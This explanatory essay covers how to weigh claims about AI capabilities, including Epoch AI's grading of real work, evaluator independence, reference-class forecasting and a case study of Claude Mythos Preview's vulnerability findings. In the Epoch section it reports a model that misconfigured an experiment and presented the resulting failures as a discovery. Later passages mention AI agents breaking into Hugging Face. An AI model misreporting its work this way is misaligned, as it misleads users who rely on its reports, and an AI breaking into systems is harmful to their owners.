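### Epoch AI's grading of real work

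Epoch AI avoided the problem of self-assessment by grading finished work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks drawn from the staff's regular jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders applied the same criteria as for a human colleague, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could hand the task to the model. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%.

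Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria. The researchers would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of runs could return no answer, then presented these failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. A user in a hurry might have passed that finding on as a success.

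In November, Epoch AI tested six newer models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be wary of any test graded by a model.

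The choice and number of tasks both affect how much these results should count. Epoch AI had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough on the first try. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore partly reflects which tasks remained. The results also cover only 11 tasks. If the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average gap over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then probably be real, but its size would be very uncertain.

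A different choice of tasks can also reverse the order. In the same month, the analyst firm SemiAnalysis put GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own test of professional work, which used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, and Astra poor at software engineering despite its overall lead. Together, the two tests give little support to the claim that one of these models is simply better at professional work. Someone who needs research and graphics should give more weight to Epoch AI's result, and a law firm should look first at the legal tasks in the SemiAnalysis test.

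### Who gets to report, and on what

Reports that reach the public are not a random sample of experiences, and several things decide which ones do.

Before a launch, the lab chooses who may try the model, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited again has some reason to be kind. The gaps such a reviewer describes are therefore more informative than the praise. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had used Fable 5.2 "quite a bit" before its release and published *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) on launch day. He called the model very impressive and "almost" an artificial general intelligence, but added that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He also stated that the showpiece in his post came from a single prompt without further feedback. That makes it better evidence than a clip of unknown origin, which may be the best of many attempts.

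When a lab chooses which reports to quote, the quoted reports can provide almost no evidence for its claim. Suppose a lab gives its model to 20 testers and quotes three who liked it. If the claim is true and each tester has an 80% chance of liking the model, the lab is practically certain to find three. If the claim is false and the chance is 40%, the lab will still find three 99.6% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of the three quotations is about 1.004. If the reader had instead picked three practitioners at random and all three liked the model, the ratio would be 8.

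Testers may have signed contracts that limit what they can say, or may depend on the lab for money. Because OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath was undisclosed, readers couldn't take it into account. Payment matters most when it depends on the answer. METR paid about 70% of the people in its survey, but they had no reason to expect more money for reporting larger gains.

Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that need judgement. A positive report about a clearly defined task is therefore weak evidence about an open-ended one. Experts may also bring harder cases than novices do, so a disappointed expert and a pleased novice can both be describing the same model accurately.

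Fable 5.1 scored 65% in Epoch AI's October round, and Fable 5.2 scored 82% in November. Even allowing for changes in the tasks, a careful report on Fable 5.1 was badly out of date within a month. Reports of failure go out of date faster than reports of success, because a new version may well manage a task that the earlier one could not, and it can probably still do what the earlier one did reliably.

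People are more likely to post about surprising results than ordinary ones. Suppose that of 100 users, 20 have a spectacular success, 60 get ordinary results and 20 are let down. If half of the first group, 5% of the second and 10% of the third post about their results, 10 of the 15 posts will describe spectacular successes, even though only a fifth of users had one.

The table gives rough figures, based on these considerations, for a claim that a model does a certain kind of work well. Apart from the calculation in the top row, the probabilities are guesses, because nobody has measured how often such reports follow true claims and how often they follow false ones.

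| Favourable report | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three testimonials that the lab picked from 20 testers | Nearly 100% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| A user's impression of working faster | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Praise from a reviewer with early access | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Success on a practitioner's own tasks | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| A pass on many tasks against a standard that an outsider set in advance | 70% | 10% | 7 |

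Even ten impressions of working faster, if truly independent, would have a combined ratio of only about 6, slightly less than that of a single well-designed test.

### What outside evaluators add

Some organisations, such as METR, mainly test models, sometimes with access that ordinary users don't have. They can examine a model before its release, run the same test on several models and investigate incidents inside a company. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with such evaluators, despite doubts about how mature the science is and how independent the field is.

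Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) says that once the leading companies had promised outsiders access to their operations, the question became how to make the results useful. An evaluator's finding changes the odds that a lab's claim is true only if it could have gone against the lab. The announcement that evaluators have been let in has a likelihood ratio near 1 when labs with true claims and labs with false ones may both make it, which is especially likely if they expect to control what comes out.

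Suppose an evaluator is as accurate as the independent tester in the earlier example, whose confirmation had a ratio of 3. An unfavourable report then has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh. Three different arrangements change what readers learn:

- **The evaluator publishes everything.** Readers get the full benefit of either result.
- **The lab can block a report, but readers know that the test took place and when to expect the result.** Continued silence then means roughly what an unfavourable report would have meant, and odds of 2 to 1 fall to 2 to 7 (22%), or somewhat less far if the report may simply be late.
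- **The lab secretly hires three evaluators and releases one favourable report.** It can find one 66% of the time even if the claim is false, so the ratio drops from 3 to 1.5.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, says evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the lab and accept no payment that depends on what they find. It also says labs should bring in several organisations, and evaluators should disclose the terms of their access and any disagreements among themselves. Using several evaluators helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If they all test a model in an environment the lab built, they may all miss the same flaw.

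Practice had not reached that standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objected that claims about the safety of AI systems still rested entirely on the companies' own tests or on assessors the companies had picked. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook serious risks and protect companies more than the public.

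Readers can judge evaluators who publish their evidence along with their verdict. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should do this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). If an evaluator publishes only a general judgement, readers can't tell whether the investigation was any good, and companies can get away with choosing friendly investigators. In Bovens and Hartmann's terms, published methods and data give readers a basis for estimating the chance that the witness is reliable.

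Cotra also points out that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are often too general for an evaluator to prove or disprove. She would have outside investigators gather new evidence on such questions, as scientists do, before anyone talks of verification. Her example of openness is METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, and companies may insist on removing trade secrets from such reports. Outsiders can follow METR's reasoning and disagree with it, but they still have to trust that the investigators described honestly what they saw.

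## How can several reference classes be combined into one estimate?

Most capability claims belong to several reference classes with different base rates, so a forecaster needs to settle on a prior before applying a likelihood ratio. In *Daniel Kahneman — Dyads, And Other Mysteries* (2023), Joseph Walker asked Kahneman how to choose among reference classes. Kahneman said he expected Flyvbjerg would advise picking more than one and looking at the statistics for all of them. He said that if the rates roughly agree, the forecaster is probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking". He added that superforecasters usually look for more than one class too.

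Someone may think more and still have rates that disagree. The following steps turn them into one estimate:

1. Write the resolution rule.
2. Name at least three reference classes, with a reason and a weight for each, before looking up any rates.
3. Record each class's base rate and the number of cases behind it.
4. Combine the rates into one prior.
5. Apply the evidence specific to this claim.
6. Report the estimate, and how much it would change with a different class.

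The forecaster should also settle the prior before looking at the evidence, which could otherwise influence it.

### Three rates for one claim

In this invented example, a lab called Larkspur announces that its new model reviews commercial contracts as well as an experienced lawyer. A reader at a law firm decides to count the claim as true if someone other than Larkspur tests the publicly sold version on 200 contracts, and the model finds at least as many problem clauses as the median of ten experienced lawyers without raising more false alarms. If nobody has run such a test by 30 June 2027, the claim stays unresolved.

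The reader then names three classes. Larkspur's earlier test scores are relevant because the same people probably ran the new test. Labs' claims about office work involve similar tasks. Labs' claims to match human professionals have the same kind of headline. The reader gives the classes equal weight and looks up the records:

| Reference class | Claims checked | Held up | Base rate | Compatible rates |
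|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur's earlier test scores | 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Labs' claims about office work | 40 | 24 | 60% | 45% to 74% |
| Labs' claims to match professionals | 30 | 9 | 30% | 17% to 48% |

The reader can use the number of cases to judge whether the classes' rates could differ by luck. Here the highest and lowest ranges don't overlap, so the classes do differ. If each class had only five cases, the reader would first have to shrink the rates toward the rate of a wider class.

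The past claims should also have faced a test like the new one. Larkspur's 18 successes are scores that outsiders reproduced, which is an easier test than matching lawyers, so the reader could reasonably have given that class less weight. With weights of 25% on each of the first two classes and 50% on claims to match professionals, the average would be 52.5% instead of 60%.

### Two kinds of average

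The plain average of the three rates is 60%. The other common method averages their log-odds (the logarithms of the odds). This is equivalent to converting the rates to odds (9, 1.5 and 0.43), multiplying them to get 5.79, and taking the cube root, which is 1.80. Odds of 1.80 to 1 are a probability of 64%.

The second figure is higher because, in odds, 90% (9 to 1 in favour) is further from an even chance than 30% (2.3 to 1 against). The gap between the two averages grows when a rate is extreme. If claims to match professionals held up only 1% of the time, the plain average would be 50% and the log-odds average 34%. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), presents this as an advantage of averaging in log-odds, since it gives more weight to an expert's very low probability.

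Averaging log-odds can also give too much weight to a poor record. If none of four past claims held up, the observed rate is 0%, and the average is 0% whatever the rates in the other classes. Anyone using this method has to shrink such rates toward a less extreme value first.

The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain average for cases where one estimate is right, the others add nothing, and nobody knows which one is right. It adds that a single unreliable source can move a plain average only so far, but can move a log-odds average by any amount. A commenter replied that if nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the plain average is about 1 in 100, which makes a cheap ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter simulated experts who had seen different amounts of the same evidence, found that averaging their log-odds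 worked better, and said that results from the forecasting site Metaculus also favoured log-odds on yes-or-no questions.

The choice of averaging method also depends on which errors matter most. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) showed that each way of scoring forecasts has a matching way of averaging them. The plain average goes with the Brier score, which treats probabilities of 1% and 0.1% as nearly the same, while the log-odds average goes with the logarithmic score, which treats them as very different. In the paper's example, three weather models give a 10%, 25% and 70% chance that a hurricane will hit Miami. The plain average is 35% and the log-odds average is 31%.

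The arguments for the plain average and for averaging log-odds don't fit reference classes exactly. The first assumes that one estimate is right, but no class is uniquely correct. The second assumes that each estimate comes from someone who weighed evidence, but a base rate is only a count. The plain average is a sensible default because one badly counted class can't dominate it. In the Larkspur example, the two averages differ by only 4 points, while the classes differ by 60.

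### Why not multiply the rates?

Averaging always gives a figure between the highest and lowest rates, but the right estimate sometimes lies outside that range. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) imagine climate experts who are each 90% sure of something based on separate private evidence. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the group should be more than 90% sure. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities in such cases and averaging the log-odds when everyone has the same information.

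Thorn's formula for two overlapping classes multiplies their odds, so it combines two rates of 80% into 94%, even when the general rate is also 80%. The philosopher John Pollock's *Probable Probabilities* describes a function that also takes the general rate into account, and it gives 80% when all three rates are 80%.

For the three Larkspur classes, the equivalent calculation multiplies their odds and divides the result twice by the odds for lab claims in general. If half of all lab claims hold up, the estimate is 85%. If 80% do, it is 27%, because two of the three classes then fall below the general rate. The method also assumes that the classes provide independent information. A reader who doesn't know the general rate should average the classes instead.

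### Adding the evidence

Next, two other law firms try Larkspur's model on their own contracts, and both report that it matched their lawyers. Success on a practitioner's own tasks has a likelihood ratio of roughly 2, so the two reports have a combined ratio of 4 if the firms worked independently. Multiplying the odds from the plain average (60%, or 1.5 to 1) by 4 gives 6 to 1, or 86%.

The reader also applies the evidence to each class separately. The last column shows the results for much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 50. Two independent, well-designed outside tests with a ratio of 7 each would together provide about that much.

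| Starting class | No specific evidence | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur's earlier test scores | 90% | 97% | 99.8% |
| Labs' claims about office work | 60% | 86% | 99% |
| Labs' claims to match professionals | 30% | 63% | 96% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 60 points | 34 points | 4 points |

The choice of class matters less as direct evidence gets stronger. On launch day, two people can reasonably disagree about Larkspur by 60 points. After good outside tests, they should nearly agree, and if they don't, they probably disagree about the tests rather than the class.

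The disagreement never disappears, though. The odds from the highest class are 21 times those from the lowest in every column, because the evidence multiplies both by the same number. With a ratio of 50, the chance that the claim is false is still 4.5% for someone who started at 30%, compared with 0.2% for someone who started at 90%. That difference matters if relying on a false claim would be disastrous.

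With a plain average, the reader should combine the classes before applying the evidence. This gives 86%, whereas averaging the three updated figures of 97%, 86% and 63% gives 82%. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) explains this kind of gap with two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thought a horse had probably won yesterday, and Fang thought it had probably lost. When they learn that it won, Daniel's opinion about today's race should get more weight, because he was the better judge of yesterday's. Similarly, two favourable reports are more likely if claims like Larkspur's usually hold up, so they are evidence for the 90% class. Under a rule that Elkin and Pettigrew credit to Howard Raiffa, the weights should move from a third each to 44%, 33% and 23%, which brings the average back to 86%. Averaging in log-odds gives 88% in either order, with the weights unchanged.

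### Counting one fact twice

A fact used to place a claim in a reference class shouldn't be counted again as evidence about the claim. Suppose a reader starts at 30% because claims to match professionals usually fail, then applies a likelihood ratio of one third because they think such claims are mostly hype. The estimate falls to 12.5%, although the reader has learned nothing new. An admirer can make the same mistake by starting at 90% because Larkspur's scores have held up, then applying a ratio of 3 for its reputation for accurate scores, which raises the estimate to 96%.

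To avoid this, the reader can divide the share of true claims in the class that have the fact in common by the share of false claims that do. If every claim in the class shares the fact, the ratio is 1, so Larkspur's reputation adds nothing to a prior based on Larkspur's own record. It might add something to the 30% prior, since most of the claims in that class came from other labs. A ratio of 3 would raise that prior to 56%.

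An average can also count a claim twice when classes overlap. If Larkspur had claimed earlier that a model matched accountants, that claim would be in both of the wider classes. If the classes don't overlap, the reader can merge the three records into one count of 51 successes in 90, or 57%. Pettigrew and Weisberg note in *Geometric Pooling* that averaging frequencies gives nearly the same result as merging the data when the samples are large, separate and equal in size. Larkspur's classes differ in size, which explains the 3-point gap between 57% and the plain average.

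People who exchange estimates more than once can also count the same evidence twice. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, two people each toss a coin once and combine their opinions by multiplying them, then toss again and combine again. One sees heads and then tails, and the other sees tails twice. Together they saw one head in four tosses, but they end up with the beliefs of someone who saw two heads in six, because they counted the first round twice. A reader who asks a colleague for an estimate should therefore check whether it already takes the reader's own estimate into account.

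### When the classes still disagree

After the two favourable reports, the Larkspur estimate ranges from 63% to 97%, depending on the reference class. This calls for the extra thinking that Kahneman recommended, starting with why the rates differ.

Suppose the reader splits the 30 claims that a model matched professionals by where the human score came from. In 12 cases, the lab had tested professionals and the model on the same tasks, and 7 of those claims held up. In the other 18, the lab had taken the human score from an older study, and only 2 held up. Larkspur tested its own panel of lawyers on the same contracts as the model, so the 12 cases are the closer match, and their rate is 58%. The three rates are now 90%, 60% and 58%, which average 69%. With the two reports, the estimate rises to 90%.

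A reader who divides a class after seeing its rate may again pick a convenient one, so the reader needs a reason that would have been convincing before anyone counted, and should report both figures. One such reason is that some claims rest on an unfair comparison with people, which could plausibly cause them to fail.

A short report might read: "I estimate about 86%, or 90% if I count only claims with a fair human comparison. If I started from a single class, the estimate would be between 63% and 97%, depending on the class." A colleague who disagrees can then see whether the dispute is about the classes, their weights or the strength of the two reports.

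### The objection that the numbers are invented

The likelihood ratio of 4 is a guess, so the estimate of 86% is less precise than it looks. If the ratio could be anything from 2 to 8, the combined estimate is between 75% and 92%. Starting from each class separately, with the same range of ratios, widens this to between 46% and 99%, so the two short reports settle little.

Some philosophers would keep the whole range of estimates instead of reducing it to one number. Elkin and Pettigrew see this as a way to check whether a conclusion holds under every reasonable starting point. But they point out that one person with an extreme and unsupported opinion can stretch the range from 1% to 99%. A reference class should therefore affect the range only if someone can give a reason for including it.

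People who avoid numbers still make the same guesses. If two good reports leave them unconvinced, they have in effect chosen a low prior or a likelihood ratio close to 1, but nobody can tell which.

Kahneman told Walker that on complex questions, when change is fast, "you really have no business, I think, forecasting". Judging a launch claim is easier than forecasting because the model already exists, but the base rates come from earlier models, so rapid change is still a reason to widen the range.

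### The objection that "outside view" ends arguments

In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, complains that people use "outside view" for many things besides reference classes. These include extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He estimates that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. The other uses gain credibility from research that supports reference-class forecasting. He recommends dropping both "outside view" and "inside view", naming the actual method, and saying whether a prior comes from a reference class, a model or intuition.

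A critical reviewer of the post argued that the distinction is useful and that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a term. The reviewer preferred to ask people what they mean, and thought the slogan "taboo the outside view" had made conversations worse. Kokotajlo called this milder approach sensible but stood by his own.

His complaint applies to anyone who dismisses a lab's claim "on the outside view" without having counted anything. They may be right, but their judgment is an intuition and should be weighted as one. Even a real base rate only determines how strong the other evidence has to be. To reach 90%, someone who starts at 60% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6, and someone who starts at 30% needs a ratio of 21. A detailed argument that Larkspur's model can read contracts is part of that evidence, and the reader has to judge how often such arguments accompany false claims.

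### When a threshold is enough

The choice of class matters to the law firm only if the classes give probabilities on different sides of the threshold at which it would act. That threshold depends on what the firm could gain and lose. Suppose a trial of Larkspur's model costs £20,000 and saves the firm £50,000 if the claim is true. The trial is worthwhile if the claim's probability is above 20,000 / 50,000, or 40%. After the two reports, all three classes give a probability above 40%, so the firm can run the trial.

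If the firm would gain £100,000 by letting the model review contracts with no lawyer checking when the claim is true, and lose £1.9 million when it is false, it needs the claim to be more than 95% likely to be true. Only the class of Larkspur's own scores gives a probability that high.

The firm can work backwards from its 95% threshold, or odds of 19 to 1, to find how much more evidence it needs. Starting from 30%, it needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 44. The two reports have a combined ratio of 4, so the remaining evidence needs a ratio of about 11. One outside test with a ratio of 7 would raise the estimate to 92%, still below the threshold. A second independent test with the same result would raise it to 99%, and the firm could then go ahead whichever of the three classes it started from.

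## What would these methods have said about Claude Mythos Preview?

A real claim is harder to judge than the invented Larkspur one because the evidence arrives in pieces and people disagree about what each piece means. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it was not putting on general sale, and said the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws. Outsiders checked parts of the claim over the following months. By November they had published enough to show what a reader using the procedure would have believed on launch day, at the end of May and in November.

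### One launch, several claims

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, set out Anthropic's evidence on launch day. They made four specific claims:

- The model had found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades, beyond the few they described.
- More than 99% of its findings still had no fix, so publishing the details would have been irresponsible.
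- Security contractors had checked 198 reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity grade in 89% of cases and came within one grade in 98%.
- The model was far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. In a test on known flaws in the web browser Firefox, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181.

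The main claim was that the model marked a "watershed moment for security". Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and software developers early access so that they could fix their products first. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic also forecast that other companies would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar skills.

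The headline could be false even if all of the thousands of flaws are real. If Opus 4.6 could have found most of them with the same money and staff, the count mainly reflects how hard Anthropic searched. Carlini and colleagues themselves wrote that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked.

### The classes each side could choose

Some sceptics recalled GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI withheld in 2019 and released in full nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is a reference class with one member. If a reader starts at 50% and gives that figure the weight of ten cases, one failure lowers it only to 45%. GPT-2 could also write the text that OpenAI said it could, and the doubt was about whether it was dangerous. The comparison is therefore relevant to whether releasing Mythos Preview would have caused harm, but hardly relevant to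 whether the flaws existed.

Others saw the launch as advertising by a company preparing to sell shares. The security expert Bruce Schneier called it a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. A motive to advertise makes exaggeration more likely, but a company with thousands of real findings would advertise them too. Later in April, in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) called the Firefox total "an extraordinary number".

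Anthropic's earlier claims supported the opposite conclusion. In their reruns, Epoch AI and CAIS had come within 5 points of all three Anthropic benchmark scores. Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic had sent Firefox 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, all of them real. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, credited that collaboration with fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs. If the two figures cover the same reports, about a fifth of the bugs were security problems.

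The trend in benchmark scores could support either side. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argued that the model did not break the trend after allowing for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models, but he still thought its hacking skills had crossed a threshold and become frightening. The trend was also unstable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened that to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026).

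Software maintainers had a fifth reference class, the AI-assisted bug reports that strangers had been sending them. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), maintainers had until a few months earlier known such reports mostly as "unwanted slop". Anyone who started from that record in April would have made a very low initial estimate, at a time when the record was going out of date.

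Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, published an explainer about the model days after the launch. He later reconsidered in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and put himself at "50/50".

### AISI's simulated networks

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the tests AISI ran on the model in April. On AISI's hardest puzzles, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. No model could solve any puzzle at that level before April 2025. AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems.

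The simulated networks had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Three weeks after the launch, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the company simulation in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios reported that it also beat Mythos Preview on a range of puzzles. Anthropic's predicted lead of 6 to 18 months seemed to have vanished within a month, but ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from 11% to 60%. In a May update, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the company simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. Even so, two equally good models would show a gap of 6 to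 2 or larger about one time in six. The newer version also finished the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which was stronger evidence of a lead because no other model had finished it.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model develops exploits. It estimated that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Some people who thought the two models were equal had compared GPT-5.5 with the earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

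If the trend in these figures continued, a rival that stayed 3 months ahead of it would match Mythos Preview about 4 months after the launch, in early August. Anthropic's forecast of six months was therefore probably too long, although the intervals are too wide to rule it out. In late July OpenAI reported that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, using at least three previously unknown flaws.

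### Firefox and curl

Mozilla's April release of Firefox included fixes for 271 security bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In total, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of the 423, and Mozilla attributed the remaining 111 in roughly equal parts to Mythos Preview, other AI models and older techniques.

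A high grade does not mean that anyone could use the bug in a real attack, because Mozilla bases grades on how the program crashes and usually doesn't build an exploit to check. Firefox also has several layers of defence, so an attacker would generally need to combine several bugs.

Mozilla credited the jump from 22 bugs with Opus 4.6 to 271 with Mythos Preview to both the better model and its own improved harness, which ran tests to discard false alarms, so this isn't a clean comparison of two models either. Mozilla built that harness between the two counts and found many previously unknown flaws with Opus 4.6 while doing so. Anthropic's own benchmark allows a closer comparison. Carlini and colleagues gave each model one run on each of roughly 7,000 starting points in about 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five categories, and Opus 4.6 caused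 about 250 to 275. But a crash is not the same as a distinct flaw, and Epoch AI noted that the benchmark is closed-source and also reflects skill at exploiting flaws.

The most quoted evidence against the headline came from curl, a free program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, never got direct access to Mythos Preview, but someone who had it scanned the code and sent him a report on 6 May. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg writes that the report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. His team accepted one, of low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", but said the model might do better on other code.

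Several differences between the two projects help explain the gap between one flaw and 271:

- **Earlier scans.** Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Firefox had only begun this kind of work at scale in February.
- **Size.** curl has about 176,000 lines of code, and a web browser has many times more.
- **Effort.** The curl report came from one scan that relied on reading the code. Mozilla ran many searches in parallel, each on a particular file, and had the model test its suspicions.
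- **Definitions.** Mozilla assumes that certain kinds of crash could be exploitable with enough effort. Stenberg's team rejected findings that it considered ordinary bugs or documented behaviour.

The scan did not show that curl was nearly free of flaws. In his weekly email of 12 June 2026, Stenberg wrote that 18 vulnerabilities were awaiting publication and that he expected more than 70 for the year. The project had published 188 in total when he wrote about the Mythos scan. That total reached 215 in late summer, and the October release fixed 22 more, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. The Mythos scan had found one of these 49 new vulnerabilities from five months, though some of the others may have entered the code after the scan or been known before it.

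AI tools were involved in most of these discoveries. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that the security firm Aisle had found six of the year's curl flaws with its own AI system, and Stenberg later credited the firm with 35 over roughly a year, more than anyone before it. In June, Epoch AI had inferred from the curl scan that earlier AI tools seemed to have found every flaw Mythos Preview could have. The later discoveries make that doubtful. One short scan can miss many flaws, so finding few is weak evidence of how secure the code is or how capable the model is.

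Anthropic's tools also did better on curl later. On 15 September an Anthropic researcher using the company's new scanning service reported a flaw that Stenberg's team graded high, only the third with that grade since 2021. In November the service sent 45 more claimed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg gives the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. His team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it warned about. About 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The project had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, and Stenberg did not know which model the service used.

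### A rise in serious disclosures

If AI had become much better at finding flaws, published flaws should have increased. Epoch AI (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 notable organisations, such as Microsoft and Mozilla, added to the public catalogue of known flaws. It first put June's count at more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the Mythos announcement. Revisions to the catalogue then raised that record from about 440 to about 490. Epoch AI's later update put June's count at about 1,550, a little over three times the revised record, and July's at about 2,500, about five times.

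The increase was smaller across all the bodies that add records to the catalogue. The monthly table in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 2,926 high and critical records in March, 4,125 in June (41% more than in March) and 7,995 in November.

More people were also looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI started a similar programme. SecurityBrief (2026) reported that forecasters at FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, attributed the year's unexpected rise to changes in reporting as well as AI-assisted discovery. One company had issued 3,119% more records.

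The rise is good evidence that finding flaws had become easier or more popular, but much weaker evidence about Mythos Preview in particular, because several companies' models improved in the same months.

### What a hash proves

Anthropic could not publish unfixed flaws in April, so it published hashes of some of the documents describing them. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard function calculates from a file. The commitment works like a sealed envelope:

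1. Anthropic writes a document about a flaw and calculates its hash.
2. It publishes only the hash. Nobody can work out the document from it.
3. Once the disclosure process is over, at most 135 days after the report to the software's maintainers, Anthropic publishes the document.
4. Anyone can calculate the hash of that document and compare the two. A match shows that it is the same document, because finding another with the same hash is practically impossible.

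A match proves that Anthropic had this exact document when the hash became public, but not that the flaw is real or serious, or that a model found it without help. A company could also hash a hundred guesses and reveal only the three that turned out to be right.

Anthropic partly closed that loophole with the public ledger it started on 22 May. When it withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list and is marked as withdrawn, so outsiders can count the withdrawals. The dates are less reliable, because each "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the company calculated or listed the hash. To prove a date, an outsider needs an independent copy of the page from that day.

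### What "confirmed" leaves out

On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

"Confirmed" means that one of six firms engaged by Anthropic judged the flaw to be real. The figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix, for instance because users can't normally reach that part of the code. The firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, prioritizing the most severe, so a smaller share of the other 31,590 may be confirmed. Of the 5,087 reported findings, 3,225 went to maintainers without the firms checking them. The totals also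 include findings from other Claude models.

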